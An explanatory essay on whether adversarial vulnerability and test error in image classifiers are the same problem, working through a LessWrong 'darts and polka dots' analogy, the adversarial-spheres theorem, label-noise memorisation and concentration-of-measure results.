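# Adversarial vulnerability and test error: one problem or two?

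## Test error, adversarial distance and the picture of darts and polka dots

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Researchers usually measure its quality by test error, the share of new pictures it labels wrongly. Even when a neural network has very low test error, someone who knows the network can make it mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly by changing the pixel values too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and a classifier is adversarially vulnerable to the extent that such examples lie close to ordinary inputs. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody trace the study of these attacks back to at least 2005 and credit its later popularity to Szegedy and colleagues, who found pairs of pictures that looked identical to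 the human eye but that networks labelled differently.

Researchers disagree about whether test error and adversarial vulnerability are one problem or two. Some think that a classifier that makes any mistakes at all, in a space of thousands of dimensions, must have a mistake near almost every input. Others think it depends on how the mistakes are distributed, because a few large patches of error would leave most inputs far from any mistake, while a fine scatter would not. In other work, improving accuracy reduces robustness, and vice versa. These positions are easier to compare if we think of pictures as points, so that we can describe where the mistakes are.

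### Pictures as points

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. With these numbers as coordinates, the picture is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, and altering the picture moves the point. If each value runs from 0 to 1, the space is a cube with sides of length 1.

Two measures of how far it has moved are common. L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two points, and L∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate. The two can differ greatly. Shifting every coordinate by 8/255, or eight steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, gives an L∞ distance of only 0.031 but an L2 distance of about 1.74. Changing a single coordinate from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 by both measures. For comparison, the cube's longest diagonal measures about 55.

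Nearly every point in the cube looks like television static, and photographs take up very little of it. The data distribution determines which inputs occur and how often, and a test set is a random sample from that distribution.

A classifier gives an input x the label f(x), and the true label is c(x). *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every input has exactly one true label, for instance the one a human would give. This assumption is more reasonable for photographs than for images of random noise. The error set E contains every input with f(x) ≠ c(x), and an error region is a connected part of E. Test error, written μ(E), is the probability that an input drawn from the data distribution falls in E.

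The adversarial distance d(x,E) is the distance from x to the nearest point of E, so it is zero if the classifier gets x wrong. Its average over the data distribution is d(E). For a fixed distance ε, the robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which the classifier is right on the input and on every point within ε of it. An input fails this test if it lies in the ε-neighbourhood of E, which is E plus all points within ε of it, so robust accuracy equals 1 minus the probability of that neighbourhood. At ε = 0, robust accuracy is ordinary accuracy.

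Diochnos and colleagues use both quantities because adversaries can have different aims. An adversary with a fixed perturbation budget wants to know how many inputs it can turn into errors, while one that means to turn every input into an error wants to know how far it must move them on average. That average distance, d(E), is exactly the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε. But two classifiers with the same d(E) can have very different robust accuracy at a given ε. Suppose both have 1% test error. In one, every correctly labelled input lies at distance 1 from the nearest error. In the other, half of them lie at distance 0.2 and half at 1.8. Both have d(E) = 0.99, but at ε = 0.5 the first has 99% robust accuracy and the second has 49.5%.

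### Finding the nearest error

A space of 3,072 dimensions is too large to search exhaustively, so researchers estimate d(x,E) for a real network, usually with a gradient attack. The gradient is the rate at which the network's loss (a score of how wrong its output is) rises as each pixel value rises. The attack moves the picture a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the picture is then farther from the original than the permitted distance ε, the attack moves it back to the nearest permitted point. The attack repeats this process many times. The standard version is called projected gradient descent (PGD).

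An error found at distance 0.4 proves that d(x,E) is at most 0.4, but a failed search sets no lower bound, because a better search might have succeeded. Attacks therefore give only upper bounds on the adversarial distance, and robust accuracy measured with them tends to be too high. For example, Diochnos and colleagues note that newer attacks by Carlini and Wagner broke many of the defences that others had proposed.

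*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the success of following the gradient to networks behaving in a largely linear way. The argument is easiest to see in a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 coordinates. An adversary can shift each coordinate by 8/255, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every shift then pushes the score the same way, and the total change is about 96 times the average size of a weight. If coin flips decide each direction instead, most of the shifts cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical change is about 1.7 times the size of one weight. Both alterations move the picture equally far, but the adversary's choice of directions changes the score more than fifty times as much.

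The same paper used its fast method of making adversarial examples for adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs perturbed to be hard for its current version, paired with their correct labels. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this lowered the network's ordinary test error. The result only hints that test error and adversarial robustness can improve together, since MNIST is an easy dataset.

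Each classifier has its own error set, but the sets overlap more than one might expect. An adversarial example optimised against one model often fools others, which may even give it the same wrong label. Zack M. Davis, in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), sees this as a problem for the idea that adversarial examples are only accidents of hasty training, since such accidents should differ from one model to the next.

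### When does an altered picture count as an adversarial example?

So far an adversarial example has been a nearby point of E, an altered input x′ that the classifier gets wrong by the true label of x′ itself. Many papers use something else. Diochnos and colleagues sorted the definitions in the literature by what each compares with the output f(x′):

- error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the output is wrong for the altered input;
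- prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the output differs from the output for the original;
- corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x), so the output differs from the original's true label.

The disagreements are easiest to see case by case. In every row below, the original picture shows a cat.

| Output for original | Altered picture really shows | Output for altered picture | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
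|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | dog | yes | yes | yes |
| cat | dog | dog | no | yes | yes |
| cat | dog | cat | yes | no | no |
| dog | cat | cat | no | yes | no |
| dog | cat | dog | yes | no | yes |

If the classifier was right about the original, the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions agree. If the alteration doesn't change the true label, the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions agree. When both conditions hold, all three definitions agree. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that this is nearly the case in practice, since good classifiers are right about most originals and very small alterations almost never change the true label from, say, cat to dog.

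Outside that situation, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on a simple learning problem and found significantly different bounds. In this problem, inputs are strings of bits and the true rule outputs "true" when every bit in some chosen group is 1. In an extreme case, the group has twenty bits and the learner has found the rule exactly. It makes no errors, so E is empty and the distance to the nearest error is infinite. But a random string has on average ten zeros among those twenty bits, and flipping them all changes the output from "false" to "true". This perfect classifier therefore has adversarial examples about ten flips away under the prediction-change definition, even though it labels them all correctly.

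The error-region definition is the right one for relating test error to vulnerability, because only it defines both in terms of the same set, the misclassified inputs. The prediction-change definition measures the distance to the boundary between labels, which even a perfect classifier has if it uses more than one label. A proof that every input is close to this boundary therefore doesn't show that mistakes are close. Diochnos and colleagues make this point about an earlier result by Fawzi and colleagues on Gaussian data, where small perturbations change the prediction but the new prediction isn't guaranteed to be wrong.

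*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) rejects the error-region definition for measurement because labels for the altered inputs are usually unavailable, and adopts the corrupted-instance definition instead. A proof about E and an experiment on trained networks may therefore concern different quantities, linked by the assumption that the alteration was too small to change the true label. That assumption seems safe for a shift of eight brightness levels in a photograph, but it becomes less safe as ε grows.

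### The exchange on LessWrong

The question was put in terms of darts and polka dots in a comment thread on LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers in AI safety. The thread was under a May 2018 post, *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*, in which the researcher Andrew Critch worried about the habit of telling people who care about AI safety to take up general AI research. One commenter doubted that safety research and "capabilities" research could be so clearly separated, and suggested comparing machine-learning methods by, among other things, their resistance to adversarial examples. The commenter asked whether anyone had spent five minutes thinking about how vulnerable gcForest, a method built from decision trees, was likely to be. Someone replied that they had, and that deep learning was not unusually susceptible.

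The commenter was not persuaded, and wrote that adversarial examples exist only because the classifier has learned the wrong boundary between classes, and that some methods might learn better boundaries than others. A user called catherio agreed about the boundaries, but reported that a group of researchers had begun to think of vulnerability and test error as "inextricably linked", and perhaps not even as two separate problems. Catherio cited a proof about points on high-dimensional spheres and a paper, which catherio had not yet read, that found the two kinds of accuracy strongly correlated. Catherio also believed something stronger than a correlation, that any model that tries to learn a boundary in a high-dimensional space, and consists basically of linear units with some nonlinearity, will have adversarial examples close by as long as it makes any errors at all.

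The commenter who had asked about gcForest answered by comparing the input space to a white sheet and the misclassified inputs to red polka dots. Test error is how often a dart thrown at the sheet hits red. Adversarial vulnerability depends on how far a dart that landed on white is from the nearest red. A sheet covered in tiny dots gives smaller distances than a sheet with a few big dots, even if the total amount of red is the same. In this picture, whether catherio's claim is true depends on the shape of the misclassified region.

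The commenter added an example with high test error. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each picture the label of the most similar training picture, would do terribly on images, so its sheet would be mostly red, but there would still be a splotch of pure white around each training picture. A classifier can therefore have high test error and still have many inputs with no errors near them. Another proposal was to measure the dots by starting from a misclassified input and finding the smallest change that makes the classifier get it right.

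In the notation above, the red region is E, the chance of hitting it is μ(E), and the distance from a white hit x to the nearest red is d(x,E). The average distance d(E) also counts red hits, as zeros, so it is lower than the average over white hits alone, by about 1% when the test error is 1%.

The commenter rightly warned that the sheet might mislead because of the nature of high-dimensional spaces. Widening a dot on a flat sheet by 1% increases its area by about 2%, but widening a ball in 3,072 dimensions by 1% multiplies its volume by about nineteen trillion. A two-dimensional drawing therefore misrepresents how much space a small margin around the red takes up.

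### What darts can show

Suppose N darts all land on white. If the true test error is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^N. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after N throws without an error, we can be 95% confident that the test error is below about 3/N. With no errors on 10,000 test pictures, that bound is 0.03%. Showing with the same confidence that the test error is below one in a million takes about three million pictures without an error.

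The rule holds whatever the shape of the red, so you can't learn the shape from a dart count. Darts will hit one large dot as often, on average, as a million specks with the same total probability. If the test error is one in a million, 10,000 darts will all miss the red about 99 times in 100. A gradient attack on the same classifier might still find an error next to most of the pictures, or next to hardly any, depending on how the red is spread out.

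The sheet also doesn't show that the darts follow the data distribution, which puts almost no probability on most of the cube, so there can be red in places where darts never land. Such red adds nothing to μ(E), but it still counts for d(x,E), since an adversary may move a picture to a point that no camera would produce. A classifier could in principle have a test error of exactly zero and still have an error very close to every photograph.

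One can throw the darts close to a single picture by repeatedly adding random noise to it and checking the label each time. Accuracy on inputs altered at random, by noise or blur for example, is called corruption robustness. The 3/N rule applies here too, so if 10,000 noisy copies produce no errors, fewer than about 0.03% of such copies go wrong. But nearly all of the noise's effect cancels out, as the coin flips did in the weighted sum, so even when the model labels every noisy copy correctly, there can still be an error much closer to the picture than those copies are.

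## The view that the shape of the error region decides

If the polka-dot argument is right, two classifiers with the same test error can differ greatly in how near their mistakes lie to a typical input. The difference is easy to calculate exactly on a flat sheet. Suppose the sheet is a square with sides of length 1 and its opposite edges are joined, so that a path leaving on the right comes back in on the left. Darts are equally likely to land anywhere on the sheet, and 1% of its area is red.

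### One dot and ten thousand

If all the red is in one round dot, the dot has a radius of about 0.056, and a white point lies 0.33 from its edge on average. If we shrink the whole sheet to a hundredth of its width, 100 rows of 100 copies fill a sheet of the original size. Each copy is still 1% red, so the tiled sheet is too, and darts hit red as often as before. But every length in the pattern is a hundred times shorter, so the average distance from white to red falls to 0.0033.

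The same method works for any pattern and any amount of red. Shrinking the pattern and repeating it k times along each side doesn't change the total red area, but it divides every distance by k. So a given test error sets no lower limit on the adversarial distance on the sheet.

This is because, when ε is small, the ε-neighbourhood adds a strip of width ε around the red, which increases the area by about ε times the red's total perimeter. For N equal dots of total area μ, that perimeter is 2√(πμN), so ten thousand dots have a hundred times the perimeter of one dot with the same total area.

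As long as the widened dots don't overlap, the exact area of the neighbourhood is μ + 2√(πμN)ε + πNε². At ε = 0.001, the neighbourhood covers 1.04% of the sheet for the single dot and 7.7% for the 10,000 dots. Leaving out the πNε² term would give only 4.5% for the small dots, because ε is already larger than their radius of 0.00056. At ε = 0.0066, robust accuracy is 98.8% with one dot but zero with 10,000, because every white point is closer than that to a red one.

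The deciding factor is the amount of edge, and a single error region can have a lot of it. For example, the red could be one thread, 0.0001 wide, that winds round the sheet 100 times at a slight slant before it meets itself.

| Red region (1% of the sheet) | Total perimeter | Average distance from white to red | Share of sheet within 0.001 of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round dot | 0.35 | 0.33 | 1.04% |
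| 10,000 round dots | 35 | 0.0033 | 7.7% |
| One long thread | 200 | 0.0025 | 21% |

Perimeter determines what happens at small ε, but the average distance to the red also depends on where the red is. If the 10,000 dots were all inside a square with sides of 0.2, their total perimeter would not change, but about 85% of the sheet would be more than 0.1 from any of them.

### The same sum for real classifiers

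For classifiers with two labels, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) proved an exact version of this sum in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*. The share of inputs that an adversary with budget ε can turn into errors equals the ordinary test error plus ε times a kind of perimeter. This perimeter is the probability of all correctly labelled inputs within ε of the boundary between the two labels, divided by ε. The theorem holds for any distance measure. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the total the same way into "natural error" and "boundary error". *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024) finds the same form in a probabilistic variant of adversarial training.

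Bungert and Stinson (2022) linked this quantity to perimeter in the everyday sense in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*. They proved that as ε shrinks to zero, the quantity converges (in a sense suited to minimisation problems) to the length or area of the boundary, with each part weighted by the density of data there. The weighting takes this simple form only if the densities have no jumps.

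These results use the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the classifier's output on the altered input with the true label of the original. Their boundary is therefore the one between labels, which need not be the edge of E. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, inputs lie on a line and the true label alternates in stripes of width ε. A perfect classifier has a natural error of zero and a robust error of 100%, although E is empty. We can learn about mistakes from the perimeter only if alterations of size ε don't change the true label.

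### Errors with no area, and errors out of reach

Finer and finer tiling leads towards a set that has no area but still comes arbitrarily close to every point. The rational numbers are the standard example on a line. There is a rational number between any two numbers, so every point has rationals arbitrarily close to it. But the rationals take up no length. We can list them and cover the first with an interval of length δ/2, the second with one of length δ/4, and so on. The total length of the intervals is at most δ, which can be as small as we like. A classifier that was wrong on exactly such a set would have zero test error and, for every ε above zero, zero robust accuracy.

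Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, suggested as a possible explanation that real adversarial examples might be so improbable that test sets almost never contain one, yet close to virtually every test picture. A network's mistakes can't literally form a set with zero volume, because its scores change continuously with the input. Wherever a wrong label wins by some margin, it also wins throughout a small ball around that point, so the mistake takes up some volume.

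At the other extreme, a classifier can be wrong often and still be hard to attack. Suppose a fifth of all inputs belong to one group at distance 10 from every other input. The classifier gets the whole group wrong, but it is right on the remaining inputs and on everything within distance 9 of them. Its test error is 20%, and its robust accuracy stays at 80% for every ε up to 9. Its test error is far higher than that of the classifier that fails only on fractions, but its robust accuracy at ε = 1 is also far higher.

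### How training can scatter mistakes

Wrong labels in the training data might create tiny dots, since large networks can memorise those labels. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, describe a classifier that follows the true rule everywhere except at the mislabelled training examples. Its test error is zero if those exact inputs never recur, but any input close to one of them is vulnerable.

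They also proved that a small fraction of wrong labels can make every input vulnerable if the data falls into clusters. Suppose there are 100 equally likely clusters, each with one true label and small enough to fit in a ball of radius ρ, and 1% of training labels are wrong. By their formula, about 76,000 training examples are enough for 95% confidence that every cluster contains a mislabelled example that the model has memorised. Every input is then within 2ρ of an error.

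Sanyal and colleagues made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1. They flipped some of the labels and trained a network until it fitted them all. With the noise variance set at 1, test error stayed very close to zero over a range of flip rates while the success rate of a gradient attack jumped. The attack was generous, since it could change each pixel by a quarter of its range. On the full MNIST dataset, adversarial error also rose sharply with the share of random labels, while test error rose much more slowly. One would expect both results if the placement of mistakes matters.

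Which examples have the wrong labels also seems to matter. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) constructs a case in which half the data falls into a few common groups and half into very many rare ones, with all the groups separated from each other. If wrong labels are spread evenly, every classifier that fits the training set is vulnerable on a substantial share of inputs, because each common group soon contains a mislabelled example. But a classifier can fit the same number of wrong labels and stay almost fully robust if they all fall on the rare groups. Most rare groups never appear in the training set, so they contain no memorised mistake, and each rare group that does contain one accounts for very little of the data.

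Paleka and Sanyal then compared human and random labelling mistakes on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Human annotators had mislabelled about 9% of the training pictures. A network that memorised these mistakes was almost as robust as one trained on the clean labels, while a network that memorised the same share of random mistakes was less robust. The human mistakes tended to be on atypical pictures, as in the constructed case. The comparison supports the shape view only indirectly, because it holds the share of wrong training labels fixed rather than the test error.

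### A poor classifier with safe zones

In the thread's nearest-neighbour example, the training pictures determine the size of the white splotches. If a training picture is a distance s from the closest one with a different label, moving it by less than s/2 can't change the output, because the moved picture is still closer to the original than to any training picture with a different label.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these gaps in CIFAR-10 and found that the smallest was 0.212 in L∞ distance. A nearest-neighbour classifier that uses L∞ distance therefore has a safe zone of radius at least 0.106 around every training picture, more than three times the usual attack size of 0.031. It is probably inaccurate, though. Nearest neighbour gets only about 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with more common measures of pixel distance, according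 to *Cs231n Intro To Image Classification*, a repost of notes from a Stanford course.

So the commenter was right that a mostly red sheet can have pure white splotches. But the splotches surround training pictures, while test error and robust accuracy are measured on new ones. Even with 50,000 training pictures, the zones of radius 0.106 around them fill less than one part in 10^2000 of the cube. Nearest neighbour can label a new picture outside these zones correctly and still mislabel another picture very close to it. The example shows that a classifier can have a high test error without making mistakes near every photograph, but not that nearest neighbour would be robust on a test set.

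There is some evidence that nearest neighbour would do better than a network when the classes are easy to tell apart. On an artificial two-dimensional problem, Sanyal and colleagues found that it left much wider margins around the data than three trained networks did.

### Measuring the dots from inside

The commenter proposed measuring the smallest change that corrects a mistake, which on the sheet is the distance from a red point to the nearest white. For a round dot, this distance averages a third of the radius, so it is about 0.019 for the single dot and 0.00019 for the 10,000. The measurement can therefore distinguish the two sheets, which a dart count can't. Combined with the test error, which is the red area, it also gives a rough figure for the perimeter. For round dots, the perimeter is two-thirds of the red area divided by the average distance. The measurement doesn't show where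 the dots are, so it can't distinguish specks spread over the whole sheet from specks crowded into one corner.

Finding the smallest change that corrects a mistake needs no new method. *Incorrect by Construction* (2020) points out that a search for the smallest change that causes a mistake also works for this if the right and wrong labels are swapped.

In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2020), Tao, Feng and colleagues tried a version of this with a single limit on the size of the change. They call a misclassified input a "hypocritical example" once a small change makes the model classify it correctly, because someone could use such changes to hide a model's faults during testing. One of their networks had 95.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. By shifting each coordinate by up to 8/255, they could lower its accuracy to 0% or raise it to 100%. The same kind of network trained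 on random labels had 10.2% accuracy, and they could raise that to 100% as well.

Every mistake tested was therefore within 8/255 of a correct answer, whether mistakes made up 5% of the test set or 90%. The dots could still be large, because a region can be thin in one direction and enormous in the other 3,071. Testing a single budget also gives only an upper limit on their depth. Comparing the dots of two networks would require finding the smallest correcting change for each mistake.

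### From the sheet to image space

Fitting k tiles along each side takes k² copies on a two-dimensional sheet and kⁿ copies in n dimensions. Halving every distance therefore takes four copies of the sheet, but about 10^925 copies of a 3,072-dimensional cube. With 50,000 tiles, one for each training picture in CIFAR-10, the cube would have only about 1.0035 tiles along each side, and distances would shrink by about 0.35%.

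Paleka and Sanyal ran into this problem when they tried to explain the vulnerability of real networks by memorised labels alone. They roughly estimated that guaranteeing vulnerability across the whole input space of MNIST, at a perturbation size of 0.2, would take at least 10^784 training examples. Networks trained on 50,000 examples are already vulnerable, so tiny errors scattered evenly through the input space can't be the reason. Either the data occupies a much smaller part of that space, or each error extends well beyond the training image that caused it.

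The sheet is also a poor guide to large error regions. In many high-dimensional spaces, no error set of appreciable probability can stay far from typical points, whatever its shape. For Gaussian noise, the shape that stays farthest is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, as Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. The advantage of one big dot over many small ones may therefore be much smaller for images than the factor of a hundred on the sheet.

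Finally, the sheet leaves out errors that lie where there is no data. Paleka and Sanyal give an example in which all the data lies on a line drawn across a plane. Each memorised mistake is shaped like a T, with a narrow stem that touches the line at one mislabelled point and a wide head just above the line. Test inputs fall only on the line, so they almost never hit an error, but every input under a head is a short step from one. If the heads joined up into a band 0.001 above the line, no input would be more than 0.001 from an error, and the test error would still be practically zero. Moving the band far above the line would put it out of an adversary's reach without changing the test error.

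## The view that they are one problem, proved on high-dimensional spheres

On the flat sheet, one round red dot could cover 1% of the area and leave most of the white far from it. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues proved in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) that this can't happen on a sphere in hundreds of dimensions. An error set of any shape that covers 1% of such a sphere lies close to almost every point on it. The paper first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres* and probably contains the proof about spheres that catherio cited on LessWrong.

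### Two spheres and a theorem

Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, so the researchers invented a problem whose distribution they knew exactly. Every input lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. An input is equally likely to come from either sphere, and equally likely to be at any point on it. The classifier has to tell which sphere the input is on. Most of the experiments use 500 dimensions, where a sphere is the set of all points at a fixed distance from the centre.

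The researchers searched for errors with a variant of PGD that moves the point back to its original distance from the centre after every step. The altered input therefore stays on its own sphere and keeps its true label. If the classifier mislabels this input, that counts as an error under the error-region definition, so the proof and the experiments concern the same quantity. Because every point the attack finds can occur, the search also tests the popular explanation that adversarial examples lie outside the set of inputs that can occur.

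Let μ be a model's error rate on the inner sphere, and suppose it is at most one half. The theorem is

d(E) ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n),

where n is the number of dimensions. Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a share μ of a normal distribution lies. It is 2.33 for an error rate of 1% and 4.75 for one in a million. The O allows for a constant factor, which turns out to be close to 1. The bound depends on the model only through μ, so it covers neural networks, decision trees and nearest neighbour alike.

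### The proof

The proof starts from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which sets of a given size have the smallest ε-neighbourhood. On a sphere, these sets are spherical caps, the pieces that a flat cut slices off. Gilmer and colleagues take this result from a 1977 paper by Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman. Among error sets of a given size, a cap therefore gives the highest robust accuracy at every ε. Since d(E) is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε, a cap also has the largest d(E). The last step is to calculate the average distance from a point on the sphere to a cap.

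If the cap's pole lies on the first axis, the cap contains every point whose first coordinate is greater than some value t. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, and the sphere is the same along every axis, so each square averages 1/n. When n is large, a single coordinate very nearly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n. The cap therefore has size μ when t = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so when t is small, the point must move a distance of about t along the sphere to enter the cap.

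The last step in the paper's appendix contains an extra factor of √2. The curve in the main text omits this factor and closely matches the average distances to actual caps that the researchers estimated by sampling a million points.

For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, t is 2.33/22.4, or 0.104. The cap's edge is then about 84° from its pole, 6° short of the equator, and the average point is about 0.10 from the cap. On an ordinary sphere, a cap with 1% of the surface reaches only 11.5° from its pole. The table gives the largest possible d(E) for a sphere of radius 1.

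| Dimensions | Angle from pole to edge of a 1% cap | Ceiling on d(E) at 1% error | Ceiling on d(E) at one error in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.5° | 1.19 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 77° | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 84° | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 3,072 | 87.6° | 0.042 | 0.086 |

The cap can extend so far yet cover so little of the sphere because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. In 500 dimensions, 99.7% of the sphere is within 8° of the equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. This is an example of concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly all points lie close to any set that is not tiny.

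In the table, doubling the ceiling in 500 dimensions, from 0.10 to 0.21, requires cutting the error rate from 1% to about one in a million. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that the only way to make a model much more robust on this dataset is to reduce its test error. They don't extend this conclusion to real images, and they found far more room for improvement on MNIST.

### What happens to the polka dots

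The theorem gives an upper bound on d(E) but no lower bound. How far a model falls below the upper bound depends on the shape of its error set, and the bound approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows. So the commenter was right that two classifiers with the same test error can have very different adversarial distances. But a few big dots can't leave most points far from red on these spheres, contrary to what the commenter expected.

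In 500 dimensions, a spherical cap can span a wide angle and still cover almost none of the sphere's surface. A cap with a radius of 45° reaches halfway from its pole to the equator. On an ordinary sphere it covers about 15% of the surface. In 500 dimensions it covers a fraction of about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁷, so it would take about 5 × 10⁷⁴ such caps to make up 1%. A few caps can therefore make up an error set of 1% only if they are nearly half-spheres.

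Scattering those 5 × 10⁷⁴ dots at random would put errors much closer to the average point. Widening a 45° dot by about half a degree multiplies its size by 100, so after a slight widening the dots would together cover most of the sphere. The average point would be about 0.008 from the nearest dot, compared with 0.104 from a single cap of the same total size. Shape therefore changes the distance thirteenfold in this example, and smaller dots would change it more. But even 0.104 is small compared with the typical distance between two random points on the sphere, which is 1.41.

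The commenter's other measurement, the distance from a mistake to the nearest correct answer, is also less informative here than on the flat sheet. A misclassified point in the 1% cap is on average only about 0.015 from the edge, even though no error set of that size could be more compact. This is another reason not to infer from Tao and colleagues' result that the mistakes on CIFAR-10 are specks. Gilmer and colleagues also conclude that adversarial examples on the spheres aren't a special kind of error. Because most errors of a reasonably accurate model are a small step from some correctly classified input, Gilmer and colleagues see no hope of finding a feature that identifies an adversarial example as the product of tampering.

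For this dataset, the theorem is more general than catherio's claim in that it covers every kind of model. But it doesn't support catherio's view that any errors at all are enough. If a model's only errors fill a single 45° cap, a typical point is still about 0.77 from the nearest error. The theorem's ceiling on this distance is low only if the error rate isn't exponentially small in the number of dimensions.

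### What trained networks did on the spheres

A theorem about all possible error sets doesn't show which ones training produces. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and found no errors. Their attack still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. That distance is much smaller than the 1.25 between the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere, though it is more than half the gap between the two spheres.

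With no errors in 10 million random samples, the 3/N rule puts the error rate on the inner sphere below about 3 in 10 million. At exactly that rate, the ceiling on d(E) would be about 0.22, and the network's d(E) might be close to it. But this run alone can't rule out a far lower error rate, which would make the ceiling higher and mean that the network's errors are nearer than its error rate requires.

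Pictures of the network's decision boundary show how it can be so accurate and still have errors nearby. On a flat slice through the centre along two random directions, the boundary was almost a perfect circle between the two spheres. On a slice through two of the worst adversarial examples, the network assigned the entire outer circle to the inner sphere. Slices like the second take up so little of the space that random points practically never land near the errors in them.

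The attack found errors only in high dimensions. When the researchers repeated the training with 10 to 90 dimensions, it found none, though some may have existed. At 100 dimensions, the average distance levelled off at about 0.7.

To see how close networks come to the ceiling, the researchers trained 60 more in 500 dimensions. They used three architectures: a small network with two hidden layers, a large one with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and a "quadratic network" designed to suit the problem. They trained each architecture on five sizes of training set, from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, with four random starts for each size. Several times during training, they used a million random points to estimate the error rate and 100 attacks to estimate the average distance.

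All the measured distances were close to the largest possible for the error rate at that point in training. A few were slightly above it, which must be measurement error. The networks' errors were arranged more like one cap than like a fine scatter of dots. Because this held across very different architectures, it is good evidence that test error largely determined the distance in these networks. However, the evidence covers only the stages of training at which the networks still misclassified some of a million random points. Later in training, the networks with larger training sets were too accurate to plot.

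### Accurate for the wrong reasons

The quadratic network is simple enough to show where such rare errors come from. Its hidden units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, the network calls an input "inner" when

a₁z₁² + a₂z₂² + … + a₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1.

The classifier makes no mistakes if and only if all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. The boundary cuts into the inner sphere along any axis whose coefficient is above 1, and extends past the outer sphere along any axis whose coefficient is below 0.59.

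Trained on 50 million points, the network learned all 500 coefficients correctly and had no adversarial examples. Trained on only one million, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but 325 of its 500 coefficients were wrong. From the coefficients, the researchers estimated an error rate of about 10⁻²⁰. These numbers come from the paper's main text, but a figure caption gives 394 wrong coefficients and an error rate of 10⁻¹¹. In both versions, most of the coefficients are wrong, yet the network almost never makes an error.

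Wrong coefficients can cause so few errors because they cancel out. On the inner sphere each z² averages 1/500, so the sum is close to the average coefficient. Suppose half the coefficients are 0.5 and half are 1.1. All are outside the correct range, but they average 0.8, so the sum is about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one. Fewer than one random input in 10¹⁷ would have a sum on the wrong side of 1. An adversary can find these inputs by moving an inner point towards the axes with coefficient 1.1, where the low coefficients no longer offset the high ones.

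Gilmer and colleagues estimate that in 2,000 dimensions, a classifier can reach an error rate of 10⁻¹⁴ even if it uses only 38% of the coordinates.

More training doesn't necessarily help either. The researchers started one quadratic network from correct coefficients and kept training it. Its average loss on test data kept falling, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. The loss falls as the network's answers on typical inputs become more confident, and moving some coefficients out of range can increase that confidence.

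These experiments support the view that test error and vulnerability are one problem, but they also show that it can be solved here. With enough data and a suitable architecture, the quadratic network no longer made any errors, and its adversarial examples disappeared as well.

### The same argument for other distributions

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument from spheres to every space with concentration of measure, including spaces where nobody knows the best shape for an error set. They measure concentration by a function α(b), the largest share of the space that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half the space. In a concentrated space, α(b) falls quickly as b grows.

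The proof has two steps. The first shows that if the error rate is greater than α(b), more than half of the space lies within b of an error. Otherwise, at least half of the space would be farther than b from every error, and by the definition of α, all but at most a share α(b) of the space would lie within b of that half. Since the errors make up more than α(b), some error would also lie within b of that half, which is a contradiction. The second step applies the definition again, to the set of points within b of an error. Widening this set by b′ takes in all but at most a share α(b′) of the space, so all of those points lie within b + b′ of an error.

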